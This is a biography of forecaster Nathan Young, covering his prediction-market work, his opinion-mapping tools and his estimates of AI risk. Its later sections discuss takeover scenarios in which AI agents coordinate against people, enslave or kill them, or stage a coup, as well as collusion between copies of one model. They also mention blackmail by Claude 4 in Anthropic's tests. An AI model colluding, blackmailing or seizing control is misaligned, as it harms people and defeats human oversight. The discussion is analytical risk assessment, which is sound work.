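# Nathan Young, forecaster and writer: a professional biography

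## From web development to forecasting, up to 2022

Nathan Young is a forecaster and software developer with a background in the UK. He writes forecasting questions, trades on prediction markets, and builds web tools that collect other people's probabilities and opinions, many of them about AI. The podcast episode *#8 Nathan Young on forecasting, AI risk & regulation* (2024) billed him as a "forecaster, software developer and tentative AI optimist". On the charity-funding site Manifund, Young describes himself as a forecaster at the Swift Centre, which was set up to pay a team of forecasters and have them explain their forecasts.

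In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if a particular event happens. Suppose a share pays $1 if a government falls by December and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 50% expects the share to pay 50 cents on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up, while a trader who puts it at 10% sells. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability. But a wrong price can last a long time if hardly anyone trades, or if the payout is years away and correcting the error would earn a few cents.

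Young has worked with two sites that get their numbers in different ways. Manifold is a prediction market site that runs mainly on play money, where any user can create a market. Metaculus has no trading at all. Its users enter their own probabilities, the site combines them into one forecast, and each user gets a score once the outcome is clear. Metaculus' *FAQ* calls the site an "aggregation engine" that keeps score for thousands of forecasters. (An astrophysicist, a cosmologist and a data scientist founded it in 2015.)

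The scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that a user gave to what actually happened, so users should expect to lose points by exaggerating their confidence. Compared with an honest entry, someone who believes an event is 70% likely but enters 90% to look bold gains about 0.25 points if it happens and loses about 1.10 if it doesn't. Given her 70% belief, she should expect to lose about 0.15 points on average.

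The sites also differ in who decides the answer. On Metaculus, staff and moderators manage the questions. Manifold's founders wanted to leave the decision to whoever wrote the question. In December 2021, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), announced $20,000 for James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen to build the site. In the announcement, *ACX Grants Results*, he called their plan the "Chaotic Evil" version of a prediction market. Anyone could submit a question, however subjective, and nobody could appeal the submitter's ruling. Alexander found this alarming because a submitter might rule fairly for a while to build credibility and then cheat, but interesting because the site could host questions that no stricter platform would accept. He later reported in *Open Thread 211* that Manifold had officially opened, and in 2025 the company told him that users had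 created more than 150,000 markets.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund whatever does the most good. Young posts on the EA Forum, its main discussion site. People in the movement often have to choose between projects whose benefits are decades away or may never come, such as preparing for a pandemic that might not happen, and some want explicit probabilities to help them decide. Young's early grants came from people interested in both forecasting and EA.

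### Early career

Young describes his twenties in *World's First AI Community Note*, a 2025 Substack post about an AI fact-checker. He spent about five years running an unsuccessful web development business from home, then "bounced between different jobs" in the civil service and at NGOs, and was unemployed for a while. He doesn't name his employers or give dates.

He also doesn't explain how he found EA and forecasting, the step that matters most for what came later. The closest he comes is a remark that he has long been interested in mechanisms that improve thinking, such as prediction markets, voting systems and algorithms for grouping opinions.

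Before the forecasting grants, Young co-founded one project that did reach a large audience. The Coronavirus Tech Handbook, started early in the Covid pandemic, was a crowdsourced collection of resources for people such as teachers, doctors and engineers. In *5 person dev team*, a funding application from about late 2023, his own figures for its reach were 600,000 views and 100 press articles.

### Metaculus questions and the ACX grant

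By December 2021 Young was a moderator on Metaculus and wrote questions for it. Nobody can score a forecast on a question like "Will British housing policy improve?", even though people care about the answer. The writer has to pick an event that stands in for improvement, such as a certain number of homes being completed in a given year. They also have to set a deadline, name the source that will settle the question, and decide in advance what happens if that source revises its figures or stops publishing. These choices make the question easier to settle, but they can move it further from what the reader wanted to know. Young came to see this as a common problem in forecasting, and complained in *5 person dev team* that "forecasts focus on the wrong outcomes" and ignore the things a decision maker can change.

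He also wrote a newsletter called "UK Policy Forecast". Alexander linked to it in *ACX Grants Results* and said he had already used Young's prediction market blog, apparently the same publication, as a source. Readers could suggest questions to Young by direct message on Twitter or in an open Google document. Scene Wiki's *Nathan Young*, an index of passages about him in the ACX archive, dates his first appearance there to 20 December 2021, when Alexander credited him with spotting an unusual example on Metaculus.

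The ACX grant was for $5,000. Alexander said it would support continued work on Metaculus questions and "trying to build bridges between the forecasting and effective altruist communities". He chose Young because Young already moderated for Metaculus, wrote about prediction markets, and had "useful connections" with people who might be persuaded to use formal forecasting in their organisations. Alexander described the money as a vote of confidence and as part of a wider effort to fund forecasting infrastructure, which also included the Manifold grant and $5,000 for Nikos Bosse, a PhD student who wanted to start a wiki about forecasting.

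The grant was small even for that round, in which one team got $150,000 to develop a deworming drug. It also depended on Young himself and his contacts, and had no stated target for how many questions he would write or organisations he would win over, so its success is hard to judge.

Alexander did not mention any question paid for by the $5,000 in either of his follow-ups. In his 2022 update he listed the project as writing forecasting questions for EA organisations and put "6/10" beside it, presumably a mark for how it had gone. He wrote that Young had since won "much larger grants to do much more exciting forecasting work", especially a platform for generating forecasting questions. With Alexander's approval, Young had put the ACX project "on the back burner", though he still hoped to get some questions onto Manifold or Metaculus. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), Alexander had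 no new report from Young and reprinted the old one.

In a passage collected in Scene Wiki's *Open Philanthropy*, Alexander observed that several of his grantees had gone on to get much bigger grants from the FTX Future Fund. He hoped that his backing had helped, and thought this might be the most important result of his grants programme, since it had moved more money than he had. Young's next grant fits this pattern, at about 36 times the size of Alexander's. It is unclear whether the first grant led to the second, because Young was a Metaculus moderator with a newsletter and good contacts, and might have got the money anyway.

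### The FTX Future Fund and Doubtful

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund backed by the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2022) reported that when the fund launched in February 2022, it planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million.

The fund gave substantial money to forecasting. Manifold received $1.5 million in two grants, the Swift Centre $2 million for its creation, and Sage, a forecasting platform, $700,000. Young's grant, from mid-2022, was one of the smaller ones at $182,000. The fund said the grant was for a website where people could write public forecasting questions together, for use on several forecasting sites and prediction markets. The fund also gave outsiders, called regrantors, their own budgets for making grants, but it listed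 Young's award among those it had chosen itself, either through an open call that drew more than 1,700 applications and funded 69, or on its staff's initiative.

Young built a site called Doubtful, where users drafted and edited forecasting questions together, then posted the finished versions to prediction markets. A good question takes several rounds of objections before its wording is precise, and a draft refined this way could be used on more than one site. Young had already seen crowd editing work on the Coronavirus Tech Handbook.

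Doubtful didn't work. Young wrote in *5 person dev team* that "The editing process was too complex so users didn't stick," and added that he would like to try again with a simpler process. He gave no user numbers, so it is hard to tell whether many people tried Doubtful and left or few tried it at all. Another possible explanation, which he didn't raise, is that few people want to edit forecasting questions, however easy the editing is. People came to the Handbook because they needed something from it during an emergency, whereas improving a question's wording mostly helps other forecasters.

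FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and by the 11th the FTX Future Fund team had announced their resignation in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, 2022). People who had already received grants urgently worried about clawback. The managers of a bankrupt company's estate can sometimes demand back payments that the company made before it failed, in order to repay its creditors. Nobody knew how likely that was for charitable grants, but grantees could soon consult forecasting tournaments on the question.

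FTX's collapse doesn't seem to have ended Doubtful, since Young blamed the design and still had some of the money a year later. In the late 2023 application, he reported $45,000 left from FTX, "liable to be clawed back", and listed a government attempt to recover the money among the risks to his next project. He had spent part of the FTX funding on Estimaker, a later tool for building probability estimates. If the $182,000 was all he received from the fund, he had spent about $137,000 on the two projects by then.

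### Markets about people

Young's use of prediction markets went beyond policy questions. In an EA Forum post, originally a Twitter thread, Young wrote that he had made "a number of prediction markets holding powerful people accountable". Austin Chen of Manifold later thanked him for trying a market, alongside one of his polling tools, to start good conversation on a heated topic. So Young was using markets partly to help people debate, with the price summarizing their current views.

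His best-known idea of this kind came out of the FTX collapse. Bankman-Fried had been one of EA's most prominent supporters, and many people in and around the movement were asking how they had not foreseen it. Alexander wrote in an open thread that month that he had been wondering how he could ever trust anybody again, and that Young had "figured out the obvious solution": list everyone you have ever trusted, or thought of trusting, and open a market on whether each of them is committing fraud. Young had put up some preliminary markets. Alexander had "nitpicks about the exact questions" but publicly committed that if anyone's price went above 33% for more than a short blip, he would either cut all ties with that person or publish his reasons for not doing so.

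Alexander returned to the idea in a later post, calling it "scandal markets" and broadening the question to the chance that a public figure gets into a scandal so bad that you regret associating with them. Such markets could warn people deciding whom to work with. They could also settle the argument that follows every scandal, in which associates say they couldn't have known and victims say the red flags were obvious. Alexander reasoned that the associates were right if the market had stood at 1% beforehand, and the victims were right if it had stood at 66%.

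The proposal is clever, and its argument about a 66% price is strong. A price that high would mean that people had seen enough to bet heavily on disgrace, in public, where any associate could have looked. The argument about a 1% price is weaker. Usually only a few insiders know about a fraud, and a low price shows only that they hadn't traded on what they knew. On a play-money site they would have little reason to, since they would risk exposure for winnings they couldn't spend. A fallen figure's friends could then use the 1% as an excuse, even though the price never reflected the relevant information.

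Low prices are also unreliable because traders gain little by correcting them. Suppose a blameless person's true chance of scandal is 1% and the market puts it at 4%. A trader who corrects the price ties up 96 units of play money, perhaps for a year, to earn 4. Most people would rather use their play money elsewhere, so the price stays at 4%, and many honest people end up with small numbers beside their names that look like suspicion but are mostly noise. Alexander's 33% threshold avoids this noise, but even if the prices were perfectly accurate, two out of three people at exactly 33% would never have the scandal. He seems to allow for that by giving himself the option of explaining himself in public instead of cutting ties.

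Under the rule that Manifold's founders had pitched, the creator of a scandal market would name a person and a closing date and write the question. Traders would move the price, and the creator alone would then decide whether what happened counted. This would be easy for "convicted of fraud by the end of 2023", though many fraud cases take longer to reach a verdict. For "a scandal so bad that you regret associating with them", the creator would be judging a named person's reputation, and everyone holding shares would have a stake in the ruling. Alexander had seen the appeal of subjective questions when he funded Manifold, but a question about whether someone is a crook can do harm while it is still open, whatever the final ruling.

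Young's preliminary markets never got that far. Alexander soon updated his open thread to say, "Some people took this too seriously so Nathan deleted it."

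## Tools for mapping opinions and arguments, 2023 to 2024

A prediction market needs an event that will settle the question. Many arguments, such as those over whether a law is wise or how a movement should spend its money, never have one. Young turned to statement-based polls for these. People agree or disagree with short statements, and their answers show where groups differ and what they share.

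### The Polis poll

Before building his own polling tool, Young used Polis, open-source software that Taiwan had used to consult the public on regulating Uber. His poll was about the UK's Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, a proposal to make public bodies consider the interests of people not yet born. He challenged readers of the EA Forum to write statements that most people would agree with.

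Participants in a Polis poll see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements, each up to 140 characters long, for others to vote on. The votes make a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. The table usually has many gaps because a large discussion produces more statements than anyone can realistically answer, as Grossi (2026) explains in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*.

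The software then works out who votes alike. Suppose Ann and Ben vote the same way on four statements out of five, while Cat matches Ann on two and Ben on one. Ann and Ben belong together and Cat stands apart. But all three gave the same answer to one statement, and a compromise might start there. With many voters and statements, Polis turns the table into a flat map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the votes vary most. People who vote alike land near each other, and Polis divides the map into groups.

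Respondents to Young's poll fell into two groups. As one forum reader interpreted them, the first wanted long-term thinking to play a bigger part in public life but did not support this bill. The second didn't want government broadly involved, and many of its members also had different views on existential risk. A yes-or-no vote on the bill might not have distinguished between them.

The same reader warned that the groups might not be real, since small changes to the mapping or grouping could give very different results, and changes to the statements could matter even more. Later research supports the warning. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Polis can report only two to five groups, so it will find two camps even among people who mostly agree. It also starts each round of grouping from the previous round, so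 nobody can reproduce the final groups from the votes alone. The two groups in Young's poll are therefore weak evidence of two camps, and the votes on individual statements are more reliable. Gelauff also cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, in which people felt better represented by a rival algorithm's summary than by the one from Polis.

### Viewpoints.xyz

Young built Viewpoints.xyz on the same idea. He described it in his application *5 person dev team* as like Polis "but easier to use and for me to extend". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had given $110,000 for it about a year earlier. By the time of the application, Young had run three events with Viewpoints.xyz and had roughly half the money left.

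In June 2023 Young posted a poll on EA strategy, titled *EA Strategy Fortnight Surfacing Poll (89 responses so far)*. People voted anonymously and could add statements or edit existing ones for clarity. The next day Young picked out three statements that had left many voters unsure. One was that EA grantmakers should not sit on the boards of organisations whose grants they approve. He replied that he had heard funders outside EA normally sit on such boards because they want some control over their money. Another was that the FTX crisis had greatly affected how outsiders saw EA, and he asked people who agreed or weren't sure what they had in mind.

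The thread no longer shows the percentages for these statements, and readers at the time also lacked some figures. One asked how to see the number of voters. Another pointed out that knowing 30% agreed with you was little help when the other 70% might have disagreed or skipped the statement. This is a serious fault in a tool for finding common ground, because users need to know whether to reword a statement that most people skipped or argue for one that most people rejected.

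Luke Freeman, who ran the charity Giving What We Can, liked how quickly Young turned discussions into polls, and said the polls showed clusters of opinion that upvotes and comments often missed. Saul Munn, commenting on the funding application, found that voting felt like filling in a census after two or three minutes. Young wrote that people often liked Viewpoints but that he was "pretty uncertain if it is deeply useful".

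Young kept developing Viewpoints anyway. Its later product page advertises polls that an AI drafts from a topic and an audience, which the organiser can then edit and share by link or QR code. Young had also asked the EA Forum's team to make his polls work inside posts. The forum launched its own built-in polls in April 2025, according to its *Polls* page, but it is unclear whether his experiments influenced this.

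### Estimaker

A poll can show that people disagree about AI risk without showing which step of the argument they disagree on. Young tried to address this with Estimaker. Users laid out an argument as a diagram of connected boxes and gave each step a probability, and the software calculated the result. It resembled an existing tool called Guesstimate, but Young wanted boxes that people could easily move as they reframed a problem.

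He showed such a diagram in *AI risk/reward*, an EA Forum post of 4 May 2023 with a "simple model" of how AI might turn out. The diagram had a program underneath it, written in Squiggle, a language for calculating with uncertain estimates. Young linked steps to Manifold markets by hand, putting the markets' identifiers in the program's comments. The links seem to have let readers compare his numbers with market prices, but not to have fed those prices into the calculation. He also tried having a GPT model create the boxes, but called the results "pretty bad".

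Young didn't name the tool in that post, but it was almost certainly Estimaker or an early version of it. He told a commenter that he might interview researchers, build their models too and perhaps put up a website. He then did so in *AI Probability Trees*, where he sent readers to Estimaker's site for "all the graphs I've done so far". Nuño Sempere, a fellow forecaster, also said Young used Estimaker in these interviews.

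The interview with Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, shows how it worked. Grace gave a 50% chance that by 2040 AI tools could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff. She thought AI agents would control most of the resources in 70% of those worlds, that they would achieve their goals in 90% of those, and that the goals would be bad in half of those. Multiplying the four probabilities gives just under 16%. She also gave a 25% chance that policy would delay AGI by ten years, which would remove 30% of the danger. Including that chance lowers the figure to about 15%.

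Young's write-up contains an error. He listed six possible outcomes as covering every case without overlap, but their probabilities add up to 112%. He wrote 12% for the worlds "saved by policy", but the figure is about 1.2% based on Grace's numbers.

Grace first put the chance of bad goals at 25%, then doubled it because the final results looked too low. This is reasonable if you trust your overall judgement more than your judgement of one step, but it means the tree's 15% partly reflects a conclusion she already held and shouldn't count as independent support for it. Young said he wanted a graph in which people could enter their true values "and get results that seem right to them". The trees are still useful for comparing people, since two researchers with the same total may have reached it by different steps. Another instalment of *AI Probability Trees* broke down a published argument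 by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The argument's six steps multiply to about 5%, although Carlsmith no longer fully endorsed the numbers.

By late 2023 Estimaker had 70 users, and Young said they included at least one group of key decision makers. Marcus Buffet, who tried it in an interview with Young, said he would have paid for the consultation. Munn signed up alone, saw a snowflake, a percentage and a cursor for entering code, and had no idea what to do next. Much of the value may have come from having Young there to ask the questions. An expert interview took about 90 minutes, which limits how many people the method can reach.

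Sempere, who said he had too many conflicts of interest to fund the work himself, imagined people using the tools in sequence. A poll would reveal a disagreement, people from each side would build models of it, and the public could then put their own numbers into whatever remained in dispute. Munn wanted a concrete plan for getting from "oh cool, this little app thingy" to regular use by academics or decision makers.

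### FindingConsensus.AI

In 2024 Young tried mapping the ongoing political dispute over SB 1047, a California bill introduced by state senator Scott Wiener that covered the largest and most expensive AI models. The bill would have required developers to be able to turn their models off and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also listed yearly outside audits and protection for whistleblowers among the bill's provisions.

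FindingConsensus.AI charted how public figures and organisations would answer specific questions about the bill. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Finding Consensus* entry lists Young and Robert Gordon as the site's founders, and Grace was among the others who worked on it. An organisation that Young didn't name had paid for most of the work for a different use, and he repurposed it when that plan fell through. He announced the site in *A new process for mapping discussions* (2024). He explained that he often defers to people he trusts, so seeing the spread of their opinions gives him a head start.

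He found that people mainly disagreed over whether the bill would reduce large risks from AI, hamstring the industry, cover many models, or in effect ban open-source AI. His main example was the number of companies the bill would affect by 2029. Some people were confident it would be ten or fewer, and others were just as confident it would be more. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, thought more than ten was almost certain, partly because nobody knew how the state would calculate the training costs that determined whether the bill covered a model.

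Most figures had never answered these exact questions, so Young's team read their public statements and guessed their answers. For instance, the venture capital firm a16z had made clear that it thought the bill would damage the AI ecosystem, so Young considered it fair to show the firm as almost certain that the bill would hamstring the industry. He decided against guessing for organisations that had said nothing specific, because he thought this would surprise readers and reduce the site's legitimacy. He had been tempted to do so because vagueness lets organisations avoid committing to a position.

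The a16z guess is easy to defend because the statement closely matches the question. Other guesses would be riskier. Someone can oppose a bill while expecting it to cover only a few companies, but a team that knows he opposes it may record his answer as "many" because opponents tend to say so. The site is meant to show where the two sides differ, and enough guesses like that would make each side look more uniform than it is.

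The team could have tested its guesses, because several public figures were happy to post statements on Twitter specifically for the site. If the team had written down its guess for each of them beforehand, it could have reported how often it was right, and how often it was wrong in the direction of the person's general stance. Young reported no such check, so the accuracy of the guesses is unknown.

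His safeguards were to label the answers as estimates and let people get in touch to correct them. He thought that if a journalist repeated an estimate as fact, that would be the journalist's error. Chris Leong, a commenter on the EA Forum, suggested letting people opt out, and Young asked whether they should also be able to opt out of being written about in articles. That's a fair reply, since public figures can't veto commentary about them. But an article normally quotes what a person said before interpreting it, while a face on a chart looks like the person's own answer, and the label is easily lost in a screenshot. People also can't correct a mistake unless they find out about the site. Young acknowledged that "legitimacy is thorny" and that people were wary of him making too many editorial decisions.

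Young had long defended putting numbers on things. In a comment on his EA Forum page, *All of Nathan Young's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that giving numbers is better than not giving them, and that thinking carefully about them is better still. That rule works well for one's own beliefs, because the person guessing can explain what he meant. But when guessing at someone else's belief, it is more important to show the quotation beside the guess than to give a number.

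Young softly supported SB 1047. Working on the site had made it easier for him to empathise with some opponents, because he agreed that much regulation is poor and governments too rarely repeal it. If he thought the risks were lower, he wouldn't want heavy regulation of a young industry either. He also admired the bill's successive rewrites, which had raised the threshold for coverage, clarified the rules on open source and dropped a planned government team, while keeping most of what supporters wanted. He hoped public discussion could work like a video game with checkpoints, where people save what they have agreed and start from there next time. Opponents would say which version of a proposal they could support, and polls and prediction markets would help them find it.

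Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and the announcement reached the EA Forum the next day. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. None of the four disagreements on Young's list quite matches this argument. The closest was about how many models the bill would cover, whereas Newsom objected to the criteria for choosing them. The veto also made it impossible to observe how many companies the bill would have covered in 2029.

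California later passed SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes in *California’s SB 53* as a pared-down successor to SB 1047. Its first requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

On LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in AI risk, the project got a cool reception, and Young asked why. One reader thought it a good use of Young's time but found the title boring and inaccurate, since the site mapped beliefs more than discussions. He already knew who was on which side and doubted that a chart would change his mind. Polls of scientists had changed it before, on nuclear power for example, but those were larger and more representative. He added that a newcomer might conclude from the chart that SB 1047 was good simply because the AI safety people backed it. Another reader thought LessWrong was the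 wrong audience, as its members already followed the arguments closely and few were trying to inform people who didn't. A third would have split the post in two, because the details of the bill distracted from the idea about saving progress in discussions.

The site was most useful to people new to the dispute, such as reporters on deadline. One journalist had told Young that this kind of site was a useful source of quotations. Young didn't yet think the site was clearly valuable, and he concluded that he should build things he would use himself.

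### Markets for choosing grants

Young had also proposed using forecasts to make decisions directly. In *Quick proposal* (2023), posted on the EA Forum on 9 July, he suggested a futarchy regrantor for Manifund. In futarchy, people agree on a measure of success and use prediction markets to choose the actions expected to raise it most. Young thought Manifund was an unusually good place to try this because it already gave individuals budgets to award as grants, and its co-founder Austin Chen had also co-founded Manifold.

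Each proposed project would get two predictions of its score on a chosen measure, one if it received the grant and one if it didn't. Projects would be ranked by the difference, which is the value the grant adds, perhaps divided by the grant's cost. Suppose traders expect a $10,000 project to score 60 with funding and 50 without, and a $1,000 project to score 80 with funding and 78 without. The larger project gains one point per $1,000 and the smaller one gains two, so the smaller one ranks higher. The regrantor would fund projects in ranked order until the budget ran out. Young considered measuring projects by the later price of their "impact certificates" (tradable claims on the good they did), a panel's score after five to ten years, or a vote on whether the grant should have gone ahead.

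Lizka, a forum user who had written about futarchy before, explained why the difference can mislead. If a market predicts a company's share price on the condition that it keeps an unpopular chief executive, traders may reason that the board would only keep her if it had learned something good about her. The predicted price then rises even if she is bad for the company. Young accepted the problem and gave an example about grants. An AI safety researcher might only apply to work on global health in a world where somebody had already solved AI safety, so the market would rate the grant highly for reasons that don't hold in our world. Lizka also thought he had understated the difficulty of finding a good measure, because a bet on a vote five years away is partly a bet on how the voters' biases will change.

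Chen's objection was more practical. He wanted to start from grantmakers' problems, and thought the most important was finding the few projects that turn out many times more successful than the rest. For that, he found a percentage less informative than a written account of how past grants had gone. He suggested that grantees create markets on their own goals, such as publishing a paper that gets more than ten citations within a year, which would at least make them state their goals. Young came to agree, and added a note at the top of the post saying that it had "some fundamental errors" and had started with a tool and looked for a use for it. He later tried something close to Chen's suggestion on Manifund, where he linked to a market about a biotech project and asked for a sensible deadline for it to make 20 antiviral candidates.

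Young was less convinced that people would manipulate the markets, because anyone who pushes a price away from the truth gives other traders a chance to profit. Pat Myron replied that some Manifold accounts existed to mess with markets, and that the site still hadn't fixed the weak incentives for long-term bets.

Calibration City, a site by a developer who goes by wasabipesto, partly tests whether prediction market prices can be trusted by comparing past prices with what happened. If a market site's prices are well calibrated, about 70% of the events it priced at 70% will have occurred. Young had wanted such a tool to exist, and asked its maker to join Manifund so that he could reward the work. He gave $10 around late 2024 and $100 the following year, writing that he often referred to the site and that a screenshot of it he had tweeted had reached 45,000 views. This kind of test couldn't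 validate his grant markets, though. Each project either gets the money or doesn't, so only one of its two predictions can be compared with a real outcome, and the difference between them can't be checked.

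## Young's estimates of AI risk and the objections to them

Young has given several estimates of his P(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He gave 3% in May 2023 and 2 to 9% in April 2024, and in September 2025 he lowered his estimate from 5% to about 1%. He specified a deadline and what would count only for the 3% estimate, so part of the apparent fall may come from a change in what he was estimating.

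### The 2023 model

The 3% comes from the diagram of AI's possible outcomes that Young had posted on the EA Forum. The diagram starts with his estimate of a 65% chance that, by 2040, AI will match the best people at all computer work and be at least as fast. As an earlier sign of such AI, he linked a Manifold market on whether an AI would be running a successful $1 billion hedge fund by 2030. An AI doing that would have to find insights, make decisions and deal with people at scale, though he acknowledged that it might just be very good at one narrow kind of prediction.

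The model then splits by how many AI agents far outclass everything else, which Young took to mean about ten times better. He gave 19% to one to five such agents and 81% to six or more. He doubted that one agent could get far ahead by improving itself, because it would have to keep its goals intact through each upgrade. It would therefore face its own version of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue its maker's goals.

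Next he considered whether the agents would avoid plans that involve slavery or genocide. With many agents, he put the probability at 85%, reasoning that language models had so far shown fairly human preferences unless someone worked to draw out different ones, and that no company wants a product that occasionally favours genocide. With few agents, he put it at 45%, because that world felt more alien to him.

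He also gave a 50% chance that the AIs' plans would go better with people enslaved and 10% that they would go better with people dead, and admitted he couldn't think of good arguments about this step. If there were many agents, they would also have to coordinate against people, which he put at 42%. Treating "enslaved" and "dead" as separate cases, his numbers multiply like this:

| Step | One to five top agents | Six or more |
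|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI by 2040 | 65% | 65% |
| This many top agents | 19% | 81% |
| They don't rule out slavery or genocide | 55% | 15% |
| Enslaving or killing people would help their plans | 60% | 60% |
| They coordinate against people | not needed | 42% |
| Product | 4.1% | 2.0% |

The total is about 6%, twice Young's answer. It leaves out two steps because he discussed them without giving a number. First, the AIs would need to control enough resources. He expected this if there were few AIs, but was very unsure if there were many. Their coup would then have to succeed. If these two steps together halve the risk, the estimate falls to roughly 3%.

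But Young had also adjusted the answer by hand, pulling it "a bit towards the superforecaster median" because this usually improves his forecasts. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.) He didn't give the size of the adjustment, but he made a similar one elsewhere in the post, on whether ageing will end by 2050. His own figure was 43%, he guessed that superforecasters would go no higher than 1%, and he settled on 13%. If he used a weighted arithmetic average, he gave their figure about two and a half times the weight of his own. He called the adjustment his "bodge factor" and said he didn't like hiding it.

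It's good that he disclosed this, but I'm not sure the adjustment helps. Superforecasters mostly built their records on questions that resolved within a year or two, so those records are weak evidence that they can forecast 2050.

The table is more useful for finding out where people disagree. Worlds with a few dominant agents have only a 19% probability but account for two thirds of the danger. Someone who doubles the 19% and leaves the other estimates unchanged gets a risk of nearly 10% before accounting for the missing steps. Young also thought the number of dominant agents was one of the most important things to find out.

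### Whether one honest AI is enough

Young thought that perhaps "you only need one good AI for stuff to go okay", the opposite of the common worry that a single bad AI could cause a disaster. He reasoned that an AI planning something awful would need other AIs to carry out parts of the plan, which would fail if any of them reported it. He suggested training AIs to report suspected wrongdoing and requiring a human to take part in any transaction above a certain size.

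This works better the more the AIs differ from each other. Suppose a plot needs ten AIs and each has a 15% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along is about six in a billion. If they are ten copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is 15%, and adding more copies doesn't lower it. Companies run very large numbers of copies of the same model. Young also expected AI agents to understand one another more easily than they understand people, and so to make better allies, which counts against his argument.

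The honest AI would also have to notice the plot, which is hard if the plotter divides the work into harmless-looking tasks. Its report would then have to reach someone who believed it and could act in time. Some bad outcomes need no plot, and if AIs gradually and legally came to own almost everything, there might be no crime to report. The argument is a good reason to use several different models and give them a way to raise the alarm, but a weaker reason to think the danger is already low.

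### P(doom) and the moratorium donation

In the same post, Young called himself one of the worst offenders for talking about P(doom), and wrote that building the model had made him see that this was a bad practice. He said people end up "arguing over a made up number" when they could be comparing predictions about the next three years or so. He thought forecasts further out than that were "terrible", which would include his own 65% for 2040 and 3% for 2050. This objection applies less to some of the shorter-term questions he attached to the model. One was whether a single language model would be ten times more competent than all the others in 2027. People can check the answer, and it bears directly on his 19%.

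Young continued to give estimates of AI risk. On the AI safety podcast Consistently Candid in April 2024, he explained why his P(doom) was 2 to 9% and discussed whether to pause AGI research. The top of that range is more than four times the bottom, which seems consistent with his remarks on long-range forecasts.

Young had already donated $100 through Manifund in 2023 to Holly Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In a comment from about that time, which almost certainly explains the donation, he wrote that the project could give "some cover for slowing down". He thought the AI companies were cooperating for now, but he wanted some pushback in case they stopped, because "Good negotiation requires alternatives if negotiation breaks down." This fits with a P(doom) of a few per cent, since a credible campaign for a moratorium can be useful even to someone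 who doesn't yet want one.

### The fall from 5% to 1%

In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, posted on LessWrong on 5 September 2025, Young (2025) wrote that "vibes-wise" he was a bit less worried than a couple of years earlier, with his P(doom) going from perhaps 5% to "like 1%". He wrote the post in about 30 minutes and said he was building up to a more robust calculation. He still thought AI was probably a very serious issue, but one to understand and not necessarily to slow down in the next two years.

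Young listed eleven considerations and marked five as lowering the risk, three as raising it and three as unclear. Among his worries was that humanity may get only one attempt at AGI. He thought it was probably fine if the outcome locks in over 1,000 years, but that people should stop building AI immediately if it locks in over ten. He also thought that the world had become less stable and that the US might "pull out all the stops" if China seemed likely to get ahead.

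Most of his reasons for optimism were about recent events. Expected dates for AGI seemed to be moving later, which would give governments more time to regulate. AI revenue was spreading across many companies, so governments could stop any one of them from deploying a dangerous system. This spread would also make it harder for each company to justify enormous spending on data centres. The public was also starting to dislike AI. His more general reason was that people have often predicted the end of the world and have nearly always reasoned badly, because they overlook solutions to the problems they see.

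A reader on the EA Forum couldn't see how all this lowered Young's estimate from 5% to 1%, which is a fair complaint. That change divides the odds of doom by about 5.2, so the new evidence has to be about 5.2 times as likely in a world that turns out fine as in one that doesn't. If all eight considerations with a clear direction were equally strong, three of the optimistic ones would cancel the three pessimistic ones, and the remaining two would have to account for the whole change. Each would need to be about 2.3 times as likely in the world that turns out fine. That is a lot to expect from a change in the public mood, and two of the five optimistic points are about the same spread of revenue.

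Young's own ranking further weakens his case for optimism. He divided his list into considerations that apply to any civilisation like ours and ones specific to our recent choices, and thought the general ones mattered much more unless they came out near 50/50. But four of his five reasons for optimism are specific to our situation, and of the general considerations, two raise the risk and one lowers it.

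### How hard alignment is

Several LessWrong readers thought Young had left out the main issue. One commenter on *My AI Vibes are Shifting* wrote that the biggest questions are how hard it is to control systems much smarter than us and whether such systems will arrive soon. Another wrote that Young's factors are "small potatoes" if alignment turns out to be quite hard.

I think they're right. Only one item on the list is about alignment, and Young marked it as uncertain. Training on text seemed to have made AI surprisingly close to what people want, but training a model to write faulty code could make it misbehave in many other ways. A third commenter added that models that agree with human values in conversation can act quite differently as agents, citing the blackmail in Anthropic's tests of Claude 4.

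If there is a 20% chance that alignment is very hard, a P(doom) of 1% requires that at most one in twenty of those cases end in disaster, even if every other case is safe. So Young has to be very confident either that alignment is manageable or that society would cope if it weren't. One of his critics gave only about a 10% chance that humanity could stop building AI if it needed to.

### Who would be in charge

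J Bostock asked whether, in the other 95 to 99% of worlds, Young expected AI to stay limited to individual uses, like a better ChatGPT, or expected AIs to be in command and happen to be helpful. Young asked in reply why SpaceX doesn't run a country. He said he expected governance to sit between many AI actors, prevent any of them from controlling everything, and tax them to pay for this.

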